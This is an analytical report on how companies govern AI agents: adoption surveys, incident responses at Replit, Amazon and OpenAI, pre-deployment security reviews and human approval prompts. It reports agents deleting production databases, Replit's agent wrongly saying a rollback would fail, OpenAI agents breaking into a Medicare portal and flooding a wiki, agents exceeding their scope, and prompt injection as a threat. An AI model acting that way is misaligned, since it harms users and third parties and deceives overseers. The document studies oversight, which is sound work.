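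Official figures are much lower than the vendors'. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey. Large companies use AI more. Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees over the six survey rounds to early October in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

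These numbers cover any use of AI, including a chatbot that drafts emails. If fewer than half of large US firms report using AI at all, then 70% of them can't have handed decisions to it. Illumio's sample must therefore lean towards companies, industries or countries that are well ahead of the typical US firm in using AI. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because whoever fills in the Census form may not know what AI colleagues use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work.

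Other business surveys give higher figures than the Census Bureau's. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. But the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That series seems to cover customers of the company-card issuer Ramp, who are probably keener on new software than the average business.

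The official survey's results also depend heavily on its wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Around 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 the figure was around 30%. Some of the rise must be real growth, but most probably comes from the new wording. On 19 October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

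Official data suggest that businesses put AI to fairly harmless uses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% use it only to assist with tasks. Production, distribution and sourcing, where a mistaken action could stop a factory or a delivery, are among the functions where firms use AI least. The data are from early 2026 and don't separate agents from other AI, but they are consistent with managers starting where little can go wrong.

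Official data show that when companies say they will use AI, they generally do. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the adoption rate matched that by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). In April 2026, businesses' answers pointed to about 22% adoption by the autumn, and the actual figure was slightly higher. But an AI subscription is enough to fulfil such a plan, and putting an agent into production is much harder.

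### A ceiling or a date

Illumio's figures hint at a limit on AI autonomy, since about seven in ten respondents were not comfortable with AI changing code or permissions unsupervised. But their discomfort varied little with the danger of the task. Investigating a security alert is mostly reading, while granting access rights can open the whole company to an intruder, yet 32% were comfortable with AI doing the first alone and 26% with the second. Managers who had worked out which actions to reserve for people would probably have shown a larger gap. Illumio did not report answers to the same question from an earlier year, so its figures don't show whether attitudes are changing.

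The evidence about what happened before companies gave agents more freedom is better, and it suggests that caution only delayed the change. In Illumio's survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Nearly half of that 56%, or about a quarter of the whole sample, allowed autonomous actions in production. These companies appear to have become more tolerant of an unchanged danger. The result suits Illumio, and accepting more risk may sometimes mean only that a company has started using AI. Still, it is hard to read the result as a sign that companies waited for safer agents.

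Companies don't seem to add the missing controls later. Only a quarter of respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies mean to lock agents down once they understand them better, "but that day rarely comes", because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Nandakumara has a product to sell, but his explanation fits managers' incentives, since a manager who restricts an agent already in use takes the blame for slowing its users down.

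Some evidence points the other way. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of respondents put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. KPMG's fall from 42% to 26% may have been a real retreat, and Hornby's banks have stopped altogether. Any of these could reflect a condition for going further, if the companies have decided what must improve first. Forrester recommends this approach, starting with bounded tasks behind approval gates and widening autonomy "only when the controls earn it". But if only a fifth of companies had a settled way of governing agents in late 2025, few could have been following such a plan.

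For most companies, reluctance seems only to delay deployment, and the length of the delay depends more on budgets, data and impatient boards than on how safe agents are. The banks may be an exception, because they expect to pay for the harm their agents cause. Researchers could learn how common such exceptions are by asking the same companies about the same list of dangerous actions every year, and asking why any answers changed.

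## Whether incidents make companies tighten control

A company that has given an agent too much freedom can take some of it back, usually after an incident. The agent causes harm, and the company finds out, works out what went wrong, and cuts the agent's permissions or requires sign-off for its changes. The new rule may last or fade. Where this process works, autonomy falls when risk turns out to be high, so caution makes autonomy depend on risk even at a company that set no conditions at the start.

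Withdrawing a faulty agent's access can limit losses more than a fixed waiting period does, but not if the company restores access with the fault still there. In an invented example, a faulty agent costs a retailer $100,000 a month. If the retailer waits six months before switching it on, it loses $1.8 million over two years, from 18 months of faults. If it starts at once, notices the fault after three months and withdraws access for good, it loses only $300,000. But if it restores access three months later without fixing the fault, and doesn't notice again, it loses $2.1 million, from 21 months of faults. Slow discovery also raises the loss, to $1.2 million if the retailer takes a year to notice, even if it never restores access.

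### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from a customer's description. In July 2025 the agent deleted a production database during a 12-day experiment by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually.

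Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Over a weekend the company began separating development databases from production ones automatically. It also improved its rollback tools and worked on a planning mode that lets users consult the agent without risking live code. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

Replit responded within days of the incident. The damage was obvious and Lemkin complained in public, so the company had strong reasons to act quickly. The separation of databases may well last, because it is a default in the product and doesn't rely on anyone remembering it or repeatedly approving anything. But Masad's announcement is only evidence of what Replit introduced, not of how well it has held up.

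A repair at one vendor doesn't protect another vendor's customers. In July 2026, a year after Lemkin's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire operational databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it gives few details, but it mentions that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand.

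### Amazon's disputed sign-off

Amazon tightened its controls after two sets of outages but denied that AI was to blame for either. In December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their cloud spending failed in one of 39 regions. Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", which it counts as user error. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Stack, that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee described two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable", but Amazon denies that the second happened. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access.

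Worse problems followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or access their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies that it requires this, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

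The two sides also disagree about the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also says the Financial Times had to correct some of its first claims. Amazon has an interest in this version because it sells coding agents, but the newspaper's version relies on leaked documents and unnamed staff.

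What a company blames for an incident affects what it does next. If Amazon blames human error for the wiki incident, it will probably correct the wiki and remind engineers to check advice, which is roughly what it says it did. If it blames the AI, it has a reason to restrict the tool.

Amazon did tighten some controls, whatever the cause. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day reset covering about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Treadwell called the measures temporary and wrote that they would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. The reset would have ended around June 2026. It worked as a condition, rather than just a three-month delay, only if Amazon used that time to fix the weakness it had identified, which was that one mistake could spread too far.

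By October 2026 Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use AI. In a memo to them, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) urges those who haven't yet brought AI into their daily work to do so "as soon as possible". Terkowitz also admits that Amazon has sometimes measured teams by how much AI they use, and calls such measures deeply flawed. A company can encourage AI use and still review what the AI produces, so the memo doesn't show that Amazon dropped its controls. But reviewing takes people, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the five months before the March outages.

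The peer review for production access may have lasted longer than the reset, since Amazon announced it without an end date. The review also isn't specific to AI, so engineers can't avoid it by disputing whether an agent was involved.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Replit and Amazon heard about the damage quickly because their own customers suffered it. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 mostly involved agents that the company was itself training or testing, and some of the harm was to organisations that had no dealings with them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

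On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

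The portal's owner heard nothing for 83 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and about 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. Better monitoring could shorten the first delay, which happened because OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government system that the agency could have been repairing.

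Publicity seems to have sped up OpenAI's response. On 4 September outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The email to Services Australia went out five days after the acknowledgement.

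OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data for more (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*). Four further cases came out in mid-October, including two that OpenAI rated critical but took months to discover or disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

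Besides changing its reporting, OpenAI says it introduced new technical and operational measures over several months, and it cancelled the release of a new model after tests, according to IANS. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. Pausing training is far more expensive than anything Amazon or Replit did in response. But a second pause within about two months suggests that the first had not solved the problem, and all of these changes are too recent to know whether they will last.

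### A sudden drop in willingness

In July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let agents change production systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Plumb (2026), *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results.

| Answer | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed production changes, or are building towards it within a year* | 75% | 56% |
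| The same, among people with the final say on AI purchases* | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future* | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's own tools for testing agents | 31% | 59% |
| Expect human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment | 31% | 30% |

*Only respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents.

The fall is probably too large to be chance. August's sample was 140 people, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents. If July's sample was about the same size and both were random, chance could explain a change of up to about 12 points, but these answers moved by 19 and 22 points. The changing mix of respondents doesn't explain the fall either. People with the final say on purchases rose from 44% of the sample to 53%, but in July they were keener on unreviewed changes than everyone else, so their larger share should have raised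 the August figure.

However, neither sample was random. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. The figures are good evidence of a change among the people who answered, but much weaker evidence about companies in general.

The figures also combine current practice with plans. In August, 32% of respondents at agent-deploying organisations already allowed unreviewed changes for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards them. The drop from 75% could therefore be mostly abandoned plans, with no live agent losing permissions. In that case, caution has stopped autonomy from rising but hasn't lowered it.

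VentureBeat's data don't establish why opinion moved. Respondents' own experience may have played a part. Of those whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. That would also explain why more respondents used testing tools while fewer trusted tests to decide alone. The news may also have influenced them, since in July OpenAI's agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face and GPT-5.6 was deleting databases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not call for AI development to slow until September, too late to have had any effect.

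The August drop may fade with the headlines if news caused it, but it should last at least until the tests improve if the cause was companies' own failures. Further rounds of the survey could help distinguish these causes, especially if VentureBeat asked the same people each time. Illumio found in October that 70% of organisations had relaxed human approval over the past year. This doesn't contradict the August drop, because a company can loosen its rules for most of a year and then tighten them.

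Reports from September also describe companies holding back. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) attributes this to fear of rogue agents. Its main figures come from a survey of 500 large companies by the IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The survey came out earlier in the year, probably before the Hugging Face hack, so it likely shows existing caution rather than a reaction to the hack.

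Most of the executives Business Standard interviewed work for technology suppliers, but some of their advice, once adopted, would be hard to undo quietly. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI favours several specialised agents over one with full access, so that a wrong decision can do only limited damage. Merging those agents into a powerful one would be a project that somebody has to propose and pay for, whereas a manager in a hurry can waive a sign-off in a minute.

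### Harm that teaches too little or too late

Near misses rarely lead companies to tighten control. Shortly before OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. The failed attempt did no damage, but an alert at that point might have prevented the breach. A company that looks only for damage will miss such warnings. The warnings may also become harder to find. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its model Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

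Outsiders who suffer the harm can't restrict the agent that caused it. Services Australia could repair its portal but could not control what OpenAI's agents did next. The law also does little to expose such harm. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like the wiki incident. OpenAI has signed an EU code that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. Much of the reporting therefore depends on the company's goodwill, although an insurer may ask questions after a claim.

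The loop from incidents to tighter control is weakest against rare disasters. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing a disaster, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The first will get through two years without a disaster 97.6% of the time and the second 99.8% of the time, so a company can learn almost nothing from two quiet years about which agent it has. It may well relax its rules in the meantime. The response to a disaster can be drastic, but it comes after the harm. Cruise's driverless cars, for example, came off American roads because of a single accident in 2023.

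Smaller failures can give early warning of a disaster if they share its cause. Lemkin got the data back, and Replit then separated databases in a way that also guards against irreversible deletions. But a stolen password or a breach of somebody else's system may not be preceded by a similar, harmless failure. A company that waits for an incident before restricting an agent's access to passwords and outside systems may therefore act too late.

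## Security review before an agent is deployed

A security review is meant to restrict an agent before it can do harm. For example, a retailer might consider an agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders, pays refunds and replies by email. The retailer's security, privacy and legal staff have to decide whether to approve the agent and what it may access.

### One agent, step by step

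The review covers only agents that someone asks about. It starts with a request from the manager who wants the agent, stating what it is for and who will be responsible for it. The company can reject the request at this stage if it bans that kind of use or if nobody will take responsibility. Some companies also sort requests by risk. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, says the bank Bradesco asks whether the project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines the risk level and the set of controls.

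Next, the reviewers classify the data the agent will handle. The refund agent needs addresses and order histories but not full card numbers, so the retailer can hide the card numbers from it. This kind of classification ranks data by how much harm a leak would do, and it can miss data that could manipulate the agent. In an attack known as prompt injection, a complaint that the reviewers classified as ordinary customer correspondence may contain hidden instructions to refund every order the customer ever made.

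The vendor then fills in a questionnaire about where it stores data, whether it trains models on that data and which outside audits it has passed. This can stop an immature product. Netskope's *Is Your Security Review Process Where AI Initiatives Go To Die?* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a pilot that began in January was still in review in May because the security team wanted compliance evidence from a startup that was 30 days old. Big vendors have gaps in their evidence too. OpenAI told customers in *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* that its standard security attestations did not yet cover Atlas, its AI browser. Even perfect answers cover only the vendor's product, and what the agent can do at the retailer depends on the retailer's own settings.

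Setting the agent's identity and access rights is probably the most useful step, because the limits still work when the agent misbehaves. The retailer gives the agent its own account, so that the logs record its actions separately, and only the access it needs ("least privilege"). The account might pay refunds of up to $50 but have no way to change prices. If the payment system enforces the $50 limit, a customer can't get a larger refund by tricking the agent. But the payment system can't distinguish a deserved $40 refund from a fraudulent one.

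A contained trial comes next. For Atlas, OpenAI recommended a small group, non-sensitive test data and no production credentials. Such a trial will find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the agent handles 500 test refunds without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 60 wrong refunds in every 10,000. The test data also won't include the fraud attempts that begin once the agent pays out real money.

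Someone then has to approve the deployment. In research by the software marketplace G2, half of respondents said approval of AI tools was led by a committee or moderately centralised. Approvers can still refuse, but they depend on what the earlier steps found, and they may be more optimistic than the staff who did the work. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners worldwide, conducted for the software company OpenText. Among top executives, 65% said their organisations had tools or processes for responding to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

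Once the agent is live, the retailer logs its actions. Logging doesn't block any action by itself, but the retailer needs the logs to trace faults and check that the agent stays within its limits.

Finally, the retailer should review the agent again whenever its model, tools or access change, because any such change can invalidate the trial's results. The retailer will know about its own changes, but it may miss a vendor's model update or a new function in a tool the agent already uses. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, warn that an agent can outgrow its limits "without any explicit institutional decision".

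### Refusing, narrowing and postponing

A review can refuse an agent, narrow its access or postpone it. Suppose the refund agent would pay out $100,000 a month with nobody checking. Refusing the agent keeps that figure at zero for as long as the refusal stands. Limiting it to refunds under $20 might cut the figure to $25,000 a month. Postponing it for six months keeps the figure at zero until then, after which it rises to $100,000 a month. By the end of the eighth month, the narrowed agent and the postponed agent would each have paid out $200,000 unchecked, and after that the postponed agent would pay out four times as much each month.

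A security review can have a lasting effect on how much agents do unchecked only if it refuses an agent or narrows what the agent may do. Holding the refund agent back until the payment system enforces the $50 limit counts as refusing, because the reviewers have rejected the current version. A six-month wait that happens only because the reviewers are busy sets no condition for approval, so it only delays deployment.

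### What security teams report

Surveys often count slower deployment, added review and reduced scope together. Apono, which sells access controls, found that security and data concerns had led to at least one of these for 98% of respondents. An outside research firm conducted the survey in December 2025, questioning 250 senior security professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Mitchell, 2026, *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*). According to the trade magazine 24x7, 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. Reduced scope is therefore counted only in the 21%, together with significant delays.

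There is also some reason to doubt the 98% figure. Every respondent agreed that an attack on agents' workflows would do more damage than a traditional cyberattack, so the question probably left little room for disagreement. In *Agentic AI Risk Survey* (Avner, 2026), Apono concludes that security chiefs want to give agents temporary access for one task at a time, which is the kind of control Apono sells.

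A survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), sponsored by the data protection vendor Protegrity, measured delays and reduced deployments separately. Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, reports that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects at 82.9% of organisations, and that 81.6% had deployed AI in a reduced form because of security concerns, for example with less autonomy or less data. At least 64% must therefore have experienced both. The reduced deployments are better evidence of a lasting effect than Apono's figure, although a company that scaled back a single chatbot would be counted. According to IT Brief Australia, 69% of respondents in the same study ran agents that could write to databases or trigger other software, but only 19.7% reported highly autonomous systems.

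Ponemon's respondents gave similar reasons for holding back. Only 38% said their organisations had fully or partly adopted agents. Asked why an organisation would not adopt them, 43% cited a lack of proper risk and security controls, ahead of complex integration (38%), poor data (33%) and cost (32%). If missing controls are the real obstacle, building them could lead organisations that now refuse agents to deploy them more safely.

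EMA's other survey suggests that many companies restrict agents' access less than they think. It covered 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, all deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, sponsored it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of these organisations. At 29%, this had measurable consequences, while about 36% had caught a near miss in time. Just over a third knew of no such case, according to TechInformed.

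In the same survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% applied least privilege. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent had authority for an action when the agent attempted it. These gaps help explain the 65%, because an agent has far fewer ways to go beyond what the company intended when its account doesn't permit it.

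Cequence profits from this finding, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. The survey also doesn't show how many of the agents involved had passed a review. But a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that only 11% of companies automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry.

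None of these surveys gives the share of agents that reviewers reject outright. In the Cequence survey, companies had indefinitely paused or discontinued 30% of agent pilots, and security was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. Security therefore played a major part in stopping about one pilot in seven, though some of those were only postponed. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* finds that 93% of leaders say governance at least occasionally keeps AI projects out of production, but that figure doesn't measure how many projects are blocked.

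A refusal may also leave the agent's access in place. Many of the stalled pilots in the Cequence survey had real credentials that nobody had revoked. If someone steals those credentials or restarts the agent, the refusal will have done little to protect the company.

### The review queue

Most of the delay may have little to do with how dangerous an agent is. If 20 requests arrive each week and the reviewers can handle 15, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 130 after 26 weeks. A new request then waits nearly nine weeks for review. In a single queue, an agent that only reads a public menu waits as long as one that can move money.

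Published waiting times are rough and mostly come from vendors. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* surveyed 200 security and technology leaders and found that network and firewall changes for AI took eight days on average. In ModelOp's *2025 AI Governance Benchmark Report*, 56% of 100 senior leaders said a generative AI project took six to 18 months to go from intake to production, including the time to build it. The number of requests is growing. ModelOp's *2026 AI Governance Benchmark Report* found that 67% of enterprises had between 101 and 250 proposed AI uses. Credo AI, which sells software to manage these reviews, reports that the share of organisations spending at least 21 hours a week on intake rises from 5% to 23% when AI spreads beyond one or two departments.

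Management can hire more reviewers, but raising capacity from 15 to 20 agents a week only stops the backlog from growing. Clearing it within another 26 weeks would take a capacity of 25 a week. The existing team could also reach 20 by spending a quarter less time on each agent. That change costs no extra money and may be hard to notice until something goes wrong.

A fast track is more promising. Credo AI suggests that once reviewers have approved a type of connection between an AI model and company systems, they should check only what is new about later requests of that type, such as which data the model will reach. It says such requests are routinely half the queue. If so, only ten requests a week would need a full review, and the remaining 65 in the backlog would be gone in 13 weeks. State of AI, an anonymous website, summarises an MIT case study of a financial firm that used a similar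 approach to cut approval time for low-risk AI from six months to days or weeks. A fast track can strengthen the review if it frees time to examine dangerous agents, but weakens it if managers learn to describe a new agent so that it matches an approved type.

Finally, people may stop asking for review. Markovic reports that AWS interviewed 154 executives and found that some teams no longer seek permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval. In the example, if a quarter of managers give up on the review, requests fall to 15 a week and the queue stops growing, which management might well mistake for a solution.

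Data from Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) also fit the view that company caution only delays adoption. Cyberhaven sells data security and measures AI use on its customers' systems. In June 2026, 42.3% of employees at its smaller customers used generative AI applications, compared with 31.5% at those with more than 1,500 employees. Cyberhaven thinks the gap exists because smaller companies have shorter procurement and lighter governance. But use at the larger companies had grown faster since January, and it should have levelled off if their reviews had capped it. These applications are mostly chatbots, though, so adoption may differ for agents with access to production systems.

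### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, which can act on websites for their users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, including prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and company data going to outside AI services. Gartner also worried that employees would use the browser to complete their security training. It advised keeping the block until companies could manage the risks, or longer at companies with little tolerance for risk. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 told the magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies".

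Some employees moved faster than their security departments. Soon after OpenAI released Atlas, Cyberhaven found that 27.7% of enterprises had at least one employee who had downloaded it, according to TechIntelPro's *Cyberhaven Reports Rapid Corporate Adoption of ChatGPT Atlas*.

It is unclear how many companies followed Gartner's advice, but within months the same abilities had reached more familiar software. In April, *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) announced that Chrome could book travel and enter data on websites for Google's business customers in the US. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

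A company that had blocked Atlas by name was now blocking a product that no longer existed, while its employees might be able to do the same things in a browser the IT department had approved years earlier. A refusal lasts only if it covers what the software does, such as acting on websites while logged in as an employee, whatever the product is called.

Companies that waited gained some safeguards. Administrators have to turn on Google's feature, and it asks the user to confirm or finish some tasks, including purchases and emails. This addresses Gartner's worry about mistaken purchases, and a company that blocked agents until they had such a safeguard was setting a condition for their use. But confirming purchases doesn't stop hidden instructions from making an agent type confidential data into a web form.

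### Making approval depend on measured risk

Two proposals from September 2026 would replace some of the reviewers' judgment with measurement. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate an agent together with the people who check it. A company sets a reliability target for a task, and their READY framework finds the cheapest form of oversight that meets it. In the simplest version, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. Cases above a chosen level of confidence go through unchecked, and a person reviews the rest. Let c be the share of cases that go through, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Reliability is then

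c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose the refund agent settles 80% of cases without review and gets 90% of them right, while reviewers get 95% of the rest right. Overall reliability is 91%. With a stricter confidence threshold, the agent settles only 60% of cases but gets 96% of them right, and reliability rises to 95.6%. If the target is 95%, the retailer has to use the stricter threshold and pay people to review 40% of refunds.

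Under READY, the company picks the threshold using one set of cases and then tests it on another. The agent qualifies only if the result clears the target with room for statistical error, and the company can't adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases. An agent that falls short stays unqualified at that target, so the review can end in refusal.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, tried this on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%, so a review based only on accuracy would have rated them about equal. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted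 its mistakes.

The method depends heavily on the accuracy of the human reviewers, which the clinical test assumed rather than measured. If the retailer's reviewers got only 90% of their cases right, reliability would be 93.6% and the agent would fail. READY can at least calculate the accuracy reviewers need, which in this example is 93.5% before any allowance for statistical error. READY also counts a wrong $5 refund and a leaked customer list as one failure each, unless the company adds a separate limit on severe losses. The company chooses the reliability target, so a manager can halve the amount of human review and still have the agent qualify by lowering the target from 95% to 90%.

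Hsu and colleagues propose a way to catch reviewers who approve everything. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, a US bank regulator, and the paper is a draft for comment. The proposal gives each agent a reliability profile that records its autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may take and the controls on it. Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. At T2 a person approves every important action, and at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

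If a bank's logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the profile classes a T2 agent as T3, however the bank has configured it. This is a sensible way to measure dangerous autonomy, since an approval given without thought isn't an effective check. A bank can test its reviewers by slipping in harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many they catch. The profile also sorts actions into 12 classes, largely by how reversible they are. The profile would normally become void, and the bank would have to test the agent again, if the bank added a more consequential class of action, removed a critical control or changed the model in a way that could alter tested behaviour.

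Profiles could also shorten the review queue. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, and a committee could not review all of those agents one by one. Hsu and colleagues suggest a profile for the platform itself, with a maximum level of autonomy that software enforces on every agent built there. Reviewers could then check those limits once. But a flaw in the shared limits would affect every agent at once, so a single breach would void all the profiles that depend on them.

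The proposal has three levels of assurance. At the first, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the bank tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. Hsu and colleagues hope that better evidence will speed up adoption, so they offer banks more autonomy in return for proof of safety. But nothing requires a bank to provide that proof. US regulators' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, and a bank that adopts the profiles voluntarily could stop at the first level without testing the agent.

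## Human approval of an agent's actions during use

Many companies let an agent into their systems only if a person approves what it does there. The usual method is the permission prompt, in which the agent asks a person to approve a single action before taking it. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a slow web page might read some files, then stop and show the developer a command it proposes to run. The developer can allow the command once, allow it from now on, or refuse. The prompt protects the company only if the developer reads and understands the command.

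### How prompts stop working

Nearly all of an agent's requests for approval are safe, so reading them seems like a waste of time. Suppose a developer answers 100 requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading each one properly takes 15 seconds. The developer would see a dangerous request once every ten working days on average, after about four hours of reading. For the other 999 requests, clicking "allow" without reading would have the same result.

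Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject a much larger share, 39%, of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They often do so for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that they object more often when a question seems worth their time.

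*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs across products and finds that most prompts show only the command on a single line, which may not be enough for a user to tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

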